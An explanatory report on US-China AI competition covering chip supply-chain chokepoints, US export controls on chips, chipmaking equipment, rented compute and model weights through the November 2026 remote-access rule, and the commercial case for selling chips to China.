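# Trade policy, industrial policy and export controls in the AI competition between the United States and China

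## AI chips, their supply chain and the three policy instruments

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government uses economic policy to gain an advantage over the other. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, subsidises domestic chip factories, taxes imports, and makes trade deals with allies and with Beijing. Beijing funds its own chip industry, steers Chinese buyers towards it, and limits exports of materials that foreign chipmakers depend on. Most of these measures concern one product, the AI chip, and the few companies that can make it. In the field, *compute* means both the processing power that trains and runs AI models and the chips that supply it.

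### Why governments aim at compute

A developer first spends compute on training, in which a model adjusts its internal parameters (weights) over a very large body of data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chips improved much more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips. They had reason to buy more because a model's prediction error L tends to fall as training compute C grows, roughly following the power law L ∝ C^(−α), where α is a small positive number. Each equal percentage cut in error therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

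Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, also takes compute. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular service gives a very large number of answers. Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with little supervision, add to the load because one request can trigger many model calls. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book on the chip industry from Taiwan's representative office, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 2026 would be the first year in which inference brings in more AI chip revenue than training. Gartner put inference at $102 billion, or 53.4 percent of the market for AI server chips, and expected its share to reach 77.1 percent by 2030. A country short of chips might therefore be able to train a good model but not to offer it to many users or run many agents on it.

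AI also depends on ideas, data and people, but chips are easier to restrict than any of these. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons. First, large clusters of chips are easy to detect, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Second, the holder of a chip can stop others from using it, whereas a published algorithm spreads very easily (the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s). Third, regulators can count chips and measure their performance, but they can hardly do the same with talent, and civil liberties limit what governments may do to researchers. Fourth, very few companies can make the best chips.

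The case for targeting compute has gaps. A satellite picture of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing, and a trained model is a file that a thief can copy. But American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* points out a further reason to target compute in China's case. China has plenty of data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, while compute is one of the few inputs that remain scarce.

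### One chip from design to data centre

A stage of a supply chain is a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that their governments can cut others off. How well AI chips fit that description varies considerably by stage. The supply chain of the B300, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia, shows this variation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) divides such a chip into logic dies, which do the calculating, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data fast enough to keep them working, and the advanced packaging that joins the two.

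US companies dominate chip design. Nvidia took 57 percent of the combined revenue of the world's ten largest chip-design firms in 2025, and its American rival AMD took another 10 percent, based on figures in *Taiwan at the Core*. In the last quarter of 2025, chips from US designers supplied 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford figures cited by American Action Forum. That share counts chips by designer, not location, so it includes some chips in China. But design is a weaker chokepoint than these shares suggest, because Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, designs its own Ascend chips. Each is less powerful than an Nvidia chip, so Huawei uses more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 server links 384 Ascend chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 chips.

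Chinese designers have more trouble replacing American software. Three US-based firms, one of them owned by Germany's Siemens, hold about 70 percent of the market for the software engineers use to lay out chips. Chip buyers have also built their AI code on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Anyone who switches away from Nvidia's chips must also redo difficult software work that CUDA already provides for free, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the first broad US chip controls, of October 2022, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

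To make a chip from its design, a factory needs machines that print, deposit, etch and inspect dozens of layers. These machines are the tightest chokepoint in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and a few Japanese firms have a near-monopoly on the light-sensitive chemicals used with them. Among the twenty largest equipment makers in 2024, American firms had 43.3 percent of sales, Dutch firms 25.7 percent, Japanese firms 20.8 percent and Chinese firms 3.5 percent. The machines also need constant servicing by the supplier's engineers, so a government can cut off service as well as sales.

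*Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, found that Chinese toolmakers won market share in etching, deposition and polishing between 2019 and 2024, while lithography remained a critical constraint. Using chipmaking equipment as a chokepoint is complicated because the United States does not control the supply alone and China is the biggest customer. In the first quarter of 2026, China bought about 30 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, $10.99 billion out of $36.55 billion.

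**Fabrication.** Taiwan's TSMC makes the B300's logic dies. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Its share of world foundry revenue reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to a market researcher cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The same researcher put South Korea's Samsung at 5.9 percent and China's largest foundry, SMIC, at 5.4 percent, as reported in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

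Those shares combine older and newer kinds of chip. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication alone at about 90 percent. Boston Consulting Group credited China with 24 percent of the value added in wafer fabrication in 2022, ahead of Taiwan's 18 percent, but China lacks factories with EUV machines. Fabrication is therefore a chokepoint for AI chips but hardly one for older kinds, such as those in washing machines.

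**Memory.** HBM consists of stacked memory chips, and each B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung had 50 and 33 percent of HBM revenue, and the American firm Micron had 18 percent (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). These rounded shares add up to 101 percent, which leaves no visible room for CXMT, the Chinese memory maker that Beijing hopes will provide a domestic supply.

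US export controls have already closed the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before the controls took effect. Memory has since become scarce for all buyers. It made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027.

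**Packaging.** TSMC then sets the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process called CoWoS. CoWoS is a chokepoint against China, but ordinary packaging is not, since Chinese firms had 28.5 percent of the revenue of the ten largest packaging contractors in 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. AI companies can therefore outbid phone makers for logic dies when these run short, but relieving a shortage of CoWoS capacity or HBM requires building new factories.

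**Server and data centre.** Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the finished chips in servers, and cloud companies install the servers in data centres. American companies spend the most at this stage, but excluding others is harder than at earlier stages because any country with money and electricity can host a data centre, and a customer anywhere can rent its chips over a network. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is investing in Thailand, Malaysia and other places. A US rule of November 2026 addresses this kind of remote access.

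### Trade policy, industrial policy and export controls

*Trade policy* sets the terms on which goods and services cross a border, through tariffs, quotas and agreements in which governments open their markets to one another. *Industrial policy* is government support meant to build up chosen industries at home, through subsidies, tax credits, equity stakes or tariffs. An *export control* legally requires exporters to get a government licence before sending a listed item to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. The categories overlap. For example, a tariff on imported chips is trade policy, but it is also industrial policy if its purpose is to get factories built.

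TSMC's factory site in Arizona shows how the three instruments differ. Industrial policy lets the US government pay part of the building cost, through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provides about $50 billion for chip manufacturing. A tariff on imported chips would also favor the factory, by making chips from Taiwan more expensive than chips from Arizona. The two instruments can be combined. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in February that the Trump administration planned to spare large US technology companies from new chip tariffs, with the relief tied to TSMC's American expansion. An export control limits whom TSMC may supply, not where it builds. It applies in Taiwan as well as in Arizona because the US rules extend to goods made abroad with American technology.

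The market researcher TrendForce, cited in *Taiwan at the Core*, estimates that ByteDance will put more than half of its capital spending into AI chips, including Nvidia's H200 and chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon, depending on how US and Chinese rules develop. The US can block the Nvidia sales by refusing an export licence, but not through a subsidy or an import tariff. A trade deal between the two governments might reverse that refusal.

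If BIS refuses, however, ByteDance's money may go to Cambricon, and the American control then works much like a Chinese subsidy. Critics made that objection in September 2022, when Washington first told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best chips to China. CSIS accepted the reasoning but concluded that a ban on chips makes sense only together with a ban on the design software and machines that China would need to make substitutes. Much of the current debate is about whether the second ban has held well enough to justify the first.

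Tariffs can also undermine export controls and subsidies. The Netherlands and Japan license the exports of ASML and Tokyo Electron, and the United States has worked with both governments since 2022 to keep advanced machines out of China. Their controls have often been looser than the American ones, and American Action Forum notes that foreign companies have filled the gap left by US suppliers. US tariffs on European or Japanese goods make it politically harder for the Dutch or Japanese government to block sales to China at Washington's request. They can also raise the price of imported machines for factories that the US subsidizes. SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, asks for coordination with allies and "predictable incentives", and its members stand to benefit from both.

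### Five aims

Officials often defend a measure on several grounds at once, and the grounds do not always agree.

*Military denial* means keeping AI chips out of Chinese weapons, surveillance and military research. This is difficult because military buyers are hard to tell from civilian ones. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, but the university then built new supercomputers with Xeons bought through shell companies. CSIS cites that case and Beijing's policy of opening commercial technology to the armed forces ("military-civil fusion") to explain why Washington moved in 2022 from blocking particular users to blocking the whole country.

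*A lead in frontier AI*, meaning the most capable models at any given time, depends on the total number of chips available. A few hundred smuggled chips would make no difference to it, though they could matter to a weapons laboratory. The early US controls were fairly well suited to protecting this lead, since they covered data-centre chips but not those in games consoles.

*Secure supply* means being able to get chips through a war, a blockade or an embargo. A factory in Arizona helps because so much advanced fabrication is in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. An export control may make supply less secure, because China has answered US controls with its own on raw materials for chipmaking.

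*Jobs* are the easiest aim to explain to voters but have the loosest connection to AI, because a subsidised plant for car chips can employ as many people as one for AI chips.

*Bargaining leverage* conflicts most with the other aims. A tariff or export control is useful in a negotiation only if the government is willing to lift it, but denial requires keeping the measure in place.

Each of these leads to a different assessment of ByteDance's H200 order. The order would bring Nvidia revenue and perhaps support American jobs. It would also give a leading Chinese AI developer more compute, which would narrow the American lead unless dependence on CUDA holds back Chinese chipmakers more than the chips help Chinese models. Estimates of the military risk depend on how much one thinks leaks from ByteDance to the army. A negotiator might prefer to leave the licence pending, as something to trade.

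Four positions have formed around these choices. Supporters of open markets want governments to mostly leave trade and investment alone, so that American companies can sell to China, earn the revenue and keep Chinese developers on American technology. Supporters of strict denial want to cut off China's access to advanced chips, whether bought or rented, and to the machines that make them, and to close gaps in the controls as they appear. A third camp wants free trade among allies, subsidies for domestic production and controls on only the few most important chokepoints. Beijing is trying to replace foreign technology with domestic products under state direction, while using its hold on raw materials and the size of its market to pressure others.

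## How US export controls on chips, chipmaking machines, rented computing and models work

Whether a shipment needs a BIS licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS has revised its chip rules almost every year since 2019, often because buyers or sellers had found a legal way round the previous version.

### Items, users and uses

BIS keeps a list of controlled products, each with a code called an export control classification number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers containing them have 4A090. An exporter finds the product's code and then looks up the destination. For AI, the most important group of countries is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group has more than twenty members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The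 chip rules treat Macau the same way.

Sellers can usually export unlisted items to China without a licence unless the buyer or the intended use is restricted. If the buyer is on the Entity List, the seller generally needs a licence for anything subject to US export rules, even ordinary laptops. End-use controls can also require a licence if the seller knows that an item will end up in, for example, a Chinese factory making advanced chips. Legally, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid liability by failing to ask obvious questions.

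The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods that never enter the United States. A processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan may contain no American parts, but TSMC makes it with American machines, from a design laid out with American software. The rule subjects such a chip to US controls when it is going to certain countries or companies. US inspectors have no general right to enter a factory in Taiwan, but TSMC complies because it could not run its factories for long without American equipment and servicing.

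Officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments can review a company's licence application, following a review policy set in the regulations. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its facts. BIS used both policies when it put the Chinese foundry SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. Items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below faced a presumption of denial, and everything else got case-by-case review. Few machines were uniquely required, because most of the equipment in an advanced factory can also make older chips, and SMIC went on to produce 7-nanometre chips. The choice of policy can matter more than the licence requirement itself. In January 2026 BIS (2026) changed only the review policy for chips such as Nvidia's H200, from a presumption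 of denial to case-by-case review, which made legal sales to China possible.

### From Huawei to the whole of China

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, citing alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran. American suppliers then needed licences, but TSMC did not, because the processors it made to Huawei's designs contained too little American content. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed, so TSMC needed a licence to make them. Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips, so in August 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover nearly any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

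Shell companies made controls on named buyers easy to evade, so in October 2022 BIS applied its chip rules to China as a whole. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a connection of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

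The rule included a connection threshold because developers train a large model by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow connections leave the chips waiting. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by changing only one. It designed the H800 for China, a version of its H100 with the connection cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI uses left at full speed. Engineers can partly make up for a slower connection by having chips calculate while they wait for data, so the H800 was a good deal closer to the H100 than US officials had presumably intended.

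The October 2022 rules also required sellers to get a licence to supply Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips above certain densities. The rules barred American citizens and residents from helping these factories without a licence, which cut the factories off from much of the servicing their machines needed.

### Total processing performance

BIS dropped the connection threshold in October 2023 and made total processing performance (TPP) the main measure. The regulations define it as

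TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Manufacturers count each such step as two operations, which explains the 2. In practice one can take the operations per second on the data sheet and multiply by the number of bits. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or more than three times the threshold of 4,800.

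Multiplying by bit length makes the score hard to manipulate through the choice of number format. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly half its 8-bit rate, but 989 × 16 gives nearly the same result as the 8-bit calculation. If the results for different formats differ, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, which doesn't count under the regulations.

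The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, so it now needed a licence. A designer might still have avoided the requirement by dividing one large chip into several small ones, each below the threshold. BIS therefore added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more.

Nvidia again designed a chip, the H20, to stay below the control thresholds. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier of the controls began. The H20 also had very fast memory, which TPP does not measure. That made it useful for inference, where reading the model's weights from memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.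 The H200 rule of January 2026 caps memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second) as well as TPP (21,000), which suggests that BIS had noticed that TPP leaves out memory speed.

In October 2023, BIS also made two changes that restricted sales based on the buyer. It added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List with a "footnote 4" designation. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains, foundries anywhere then needed a licence to send these designers chips made with US technology. BIS also required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company itself was elsewhere. A Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance, for example, now needed a licence to buy H100s.

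### Memory and machines

Chinese companies could respond to these controls by designing their own AI chips, but they needed foreign memory and machines to make them. In December 2024 BIS restricted both. It gave high-bandwidth memory its own code, 3A090.c, and required a licence to send it to China. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* lists eight new product codes and revisions to eight existing ones in the rest of the package. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) reports that BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, in a rule aimed at advanced chip production and chipmaking equipment.

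Chipmaking machines presented a harder legal problem than chips because so many come from the Netherlands and Japan. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One applies to specified types of machine going to China or another D:5 country. The other covers a broader range of equipment going to factories with a "footnote 5" designation on the Entity List. A foreign machine can fall under either version because it contains a chip made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does. BIS exempted shipments from several allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so the controls still depend on those governments for the most important suppliers.

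Companies on the Entity List can still evade its restrictions through affiliates. In September 2025 BIS issued an Affiliates Rule, which extended a listed company's restrictions to firms in which it owned at least half, but the rule lasted only about six weeks. China announced new restrictions on rare earth exports in October, Presidents Trump and Xi negotiated in South Korea, and both governments suspended their measures. Washington thus put bargaining with China ahead of denying technology to these affiliates. The American suspension was to run until 9 November 2026, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

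### The AI Diffusion Rule and the control on model weights

By the end of 2024 the controls covered China fairly thoroughly, but a Chinese company could still get compute through countries that faced few restrictions. In its last week in office the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world but exempted many buyers. The rule gave close allies almost unrestricted access and arms-embargoed countries none. It set national caps, measured in total processing performance (TPP), for dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. Companies there could get more only by qualifying for a special authorisation.

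Small purchases were exempt. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a single customer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

BIS's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also introduced a control on AI models. A new code, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the licence requirement for these weights as worldwide, like the one for chips. The control followed from those on compute, because anyone who obtains a model's weights gets the benefit of the chips used to train the model without having to own any.

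The weights control had large exceptions. It did not apply to open-weight models, because US export rules generally do not cover published information. It also did not stop foreigners from using a closed model over the internet, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. It mainly affected American companies that wanted to store their weights in foreign data centres or give them to foreign partners. A licence requirement does not stop theft, so any protection against theft had to come from the security conditions that the rule attached to storing weights abroad.

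None of this ever operated in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. American companies and foreign governments had objected to the caps. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. But BIS did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months, and until then exporters had to work out which parts of the regulations still applied.

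In 2023, BIS created a separate licence requirement based on where a buyer is headquartered. The Diffusion Rule then moved it into the new worldwide licence requirement, which the government was not enforcing, so some exporters asked whether they could now sell to Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said the requirement had applied all along. Data centre operators acting in good faith could still use and service chips they already had "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out that this included chips that might have reached them without the necessary licence.

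### Why renting was legal

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips, at home or through a foreign subsidiary, could still rent them. In a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, BIS had decided that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014. Few people then thought of rented computing as a strategic resource. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that export rules apply when hardware, software or technology moves, and a customer who runs a program on someone else's server takes none of these away.

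By 2026, ByteDance's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy a single H100, but a Malaysian data-centre company could buy thousands and rent all of them to ByteDance. The rented chips would be as useful for training a model as chips in Beijing, though the owner could cut off access at any time.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS filed a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment (comments are open until 19 January 2027). In its announcement, BIS (2026) unusually stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Treasury and the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, were then openly disagreeing over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves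 to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late to restrict sales to the company.

The rule leaves most of the 2009 opinion in place and regulates chips through their end use. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute (more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the most detailed of the early legal commentaries, stresses that the rule also covers later changes in a chip's use. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part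 in the original export.

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 758 H100s. Reaching the threshold takes far fewer of the newer chips, as the following calculations from Nvidia's advertised speeds show.

| Chip or rack | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP | Number that reaches 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 5,068 |
| H100, H800 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
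| B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 1,080,000 | 4 | 4,320,000 | 2.8 |
| Vera Rubin rack (72 chips), training speed | 2,520,000 | 4 | 10,080,000 | 1.2 |
| Vera Rubin rack (72 chips), inference speed | 3,600,000 | 4 | 14,400,000 | 0.8 |

Nvidia gives two speeds for Vera Rubin, its newest generation of chips. If the regulations count the higher one, a single rack would exceed the limit. As chips improve, a fixed threshold therefore allows fewer machines, though the same amount of computing.

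That amount is small by the standards of frontier AI. If 758 H100s each have a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and run at 40 percent of it, a fairly typical rate, they would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the old weights control began. A Chinese company could still use them to adapt an existing model, train a much smaller one or serve a moderate number of users.

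The threshold applies to each data centre, but BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning facilities whose operators network them to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A Chinese company could therefore apparently rent 750 H100s at each of four unconnected sites. It would be difficult to split a training run between such sites, because the chips need to exchange so much data, but easy to split inference, since each site could hold its own copy of the model and serve different users. The rule probably restricts training much more than inference, which fits its stated aim. According to a passage that Johnson quotes, it is meant to hinder Chinese companies in using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI).

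An exemption for recommendation systems lets online shops and social media companies keep using rented chips to choose what their users see (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This is a valuable concession to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. It also makes compliance harder to verify, because the same chips can switch from running a recommendation system to training a language model within a day.

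Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The legal basis for this deadline looks weaker than for the rest of the rule. If the chips arrived lawfully, and neither their user nor their use has changed, it is hard to identify a new export or transfer. The penalty is correspondingly indirect, in that operators who carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and operators who relied on BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 would have reason to contest them. But a data-centre company that expects to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips has a strong incentive to comply, whatever a court might decide.

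A separate provision now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". They do not need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The exemption gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage over local rivals. Microsoft could keep adding these chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. The exemption does not appear to cover the remote-access control, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of those chips to Chinese companies. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

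### Foundry checks and the end of the weights control

The November rule also tightened a control on chip production that dates from January 2025. TSMC had unknowingly made parts for Huawei's AI processors by accepting orders from another company, and BIS concluded that it needed more safeguards against such orders, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Controls and Due Diligence Requirements* (2025). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip they made was a controlled data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. They could do so if BIS had approved the designer, or if a trusted foundry or packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.

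Since November 2026, foundries and packagers have had fewer ways to overcome the presumption when they work for designers that BIS has not approved. The options depend on where the designer or its parent company is located. Stan reports that the stricter checks apply to designers in the countries that now face a licence requirement, so a small firm in Singapore with no connection to China may find it harder to get an advanced chip made. The change addresses a weakness in the earlier rule, since a front company for Huawei would naturally register somewhere that attracts little attention.

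Finally, the rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several of its licence exceptions and ECCN 4E091. The United States now has no export control written specifically for AI model weights. BIS kept the part of the Diffusion Rule that applies the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips worldwide. It needs that scope for the remote-access control, because nearly all the chips concerned are made in Taiwan and many never pass through the United States.

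### Bills in Congress

The House of Representatives had passed a bill on rented computing ten months earlier, in January 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which the New York Republican Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend US export controls to remote access. This would give BIS clear authority over the rental of a chip, even one that has not moved in years. In mid-November, ABC News reported no further progress on the bill. The new rule may reduce the pressure on the Senate to act, although a future administration could withdraw the rule much more easily than it could get a law repealed.

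The Cloud Security Act, a narrower bill introduced in June 2026 by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican John Moolenaar, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). A provider that earns most of its revenue from Chinese customers would have little reason to report misuse.

Senators have focused on other gaps. ABC News lists proposals to let Congress review licences for advanced chips, to have the Commerce Department track where chips go, and to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. In August 2026 the Republican Jon Husted and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced four more bills. Prokerala's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes one that would require the government to assess China's chips, factories,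 data centres and models, and its attempts to evade the controls, every year for three years.

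## The case for open markets and selling to China

Two groups oppose strict chip controls, and people often confuse them because both want the same export licences approved. Free traders believe governments should generally stay out of commerce. The other group opposes the controls only because it thinks selling chips to China would leave the United States stronger than refusing to.

### Free traders and sellers

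A principled laissez-faire policy would limit export controls to weapons and use no tariffs or subsidies. Clark Packard and Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describe Washington's approach to China as "reflexively hawkish economically" and "scattershot" in an essay discussed in The China Project's *To compete with China, the U.S. should admit more immigrants*. They would rather compete by attracting talented people and regulating less. The economist Stephen Moore (2026) argues more bluntly in *Government control of chip sales has a shocking downside*, criticizing "politicians and bureaucrats" for thinking they can manage the chip trade better than the market can.

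Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of the commercial argument. He told a podcaster in April that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that the world's developers should build on American chips and software, and that refusing to sell to China would leave its market to Huawei. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, makes a similar argument. Its *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) calls for controls that are "precise and strategic, not sweeping and shortsighted". That position allows some controls, and ITIF has also supported subsidies for American chip factories.

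When the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, it took a quarter of the sales value, limited the number of chips and vetted the buyers. A company that wants to sell can accept those terms, but a consistent free trader would regard them as state management of trade. The commercial argument also depends on the prediction that sales will strengthen the United States relative to China. A free trader could accept that this prediction was wrong and still oppose the controls because they distrust the officials who run them.

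### Revenue and research

Chipmakers fund new products with revenue from current ones. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* reports that American chip companies spent 17.7 percent of their revenue on research and development in 2024. At that rate, every $10 billion of lost sales would mean $1.77 billion less for research and development. ITIF concludes that Washington should keep chip controls "to a minimum", though it modeled a hypothetical break with the Chinese market, not the controls now in force.

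An industry average is a poor guide to how Nvidia would respond to having slightly more or less money. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of that revenue. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, roughly three times its total operating expenses, which include research. It therefore seems very unlikely that Nvidia would cancel a research project if it lost its revenue from China.

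Some critics add that Nvidia could use the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for American customers. CSIS's *Export Controls* rejects this for the H200, arguing that exporting it does not meaningfully displace Nvidia's newer chips. If so, H200 sales to China add to Nvidia's total revenue, even if only by a small amount.

Advocates of selling can point out that Nvidia's Chinese business is larger than its direct sales to China, because Chinese companies also rent its chips abroad. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November 2026 rule on rented chips could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. That would be at least a tenth of its data-centre revenue at the current pace, although Nvidia expects demand for newer chips to make up for the loss.

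A better argument is that export controls can weaken the incentive to do research. Companies decide how much research to do based on the market they expect, so even a company with plenty of cash may do less if its market shrinks. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) acknowledge this effect in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, although they want to keep the controls and make them work. They call the present system "the worst of both worlds" because important technology still leaks to China while American firms have less reason to invest. This argument probably applies more to makers of chipmaking machines, whose biggest customer is China, than to Nvidia.

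### Dependence and rivals

The commercial case rests mostly on keeping developers dependent on American technology, especially Nvidia's CUDA platform. As more developers use CUDA, more tools and trained engineers become available for it, which makes it harder for other developers to choose an alternative. The cloud-computing executive Aaron Ginn made the broadest version of this argument in 2025, when he called each Nvidia chip sent abroad "a new point on the board for American software and values".

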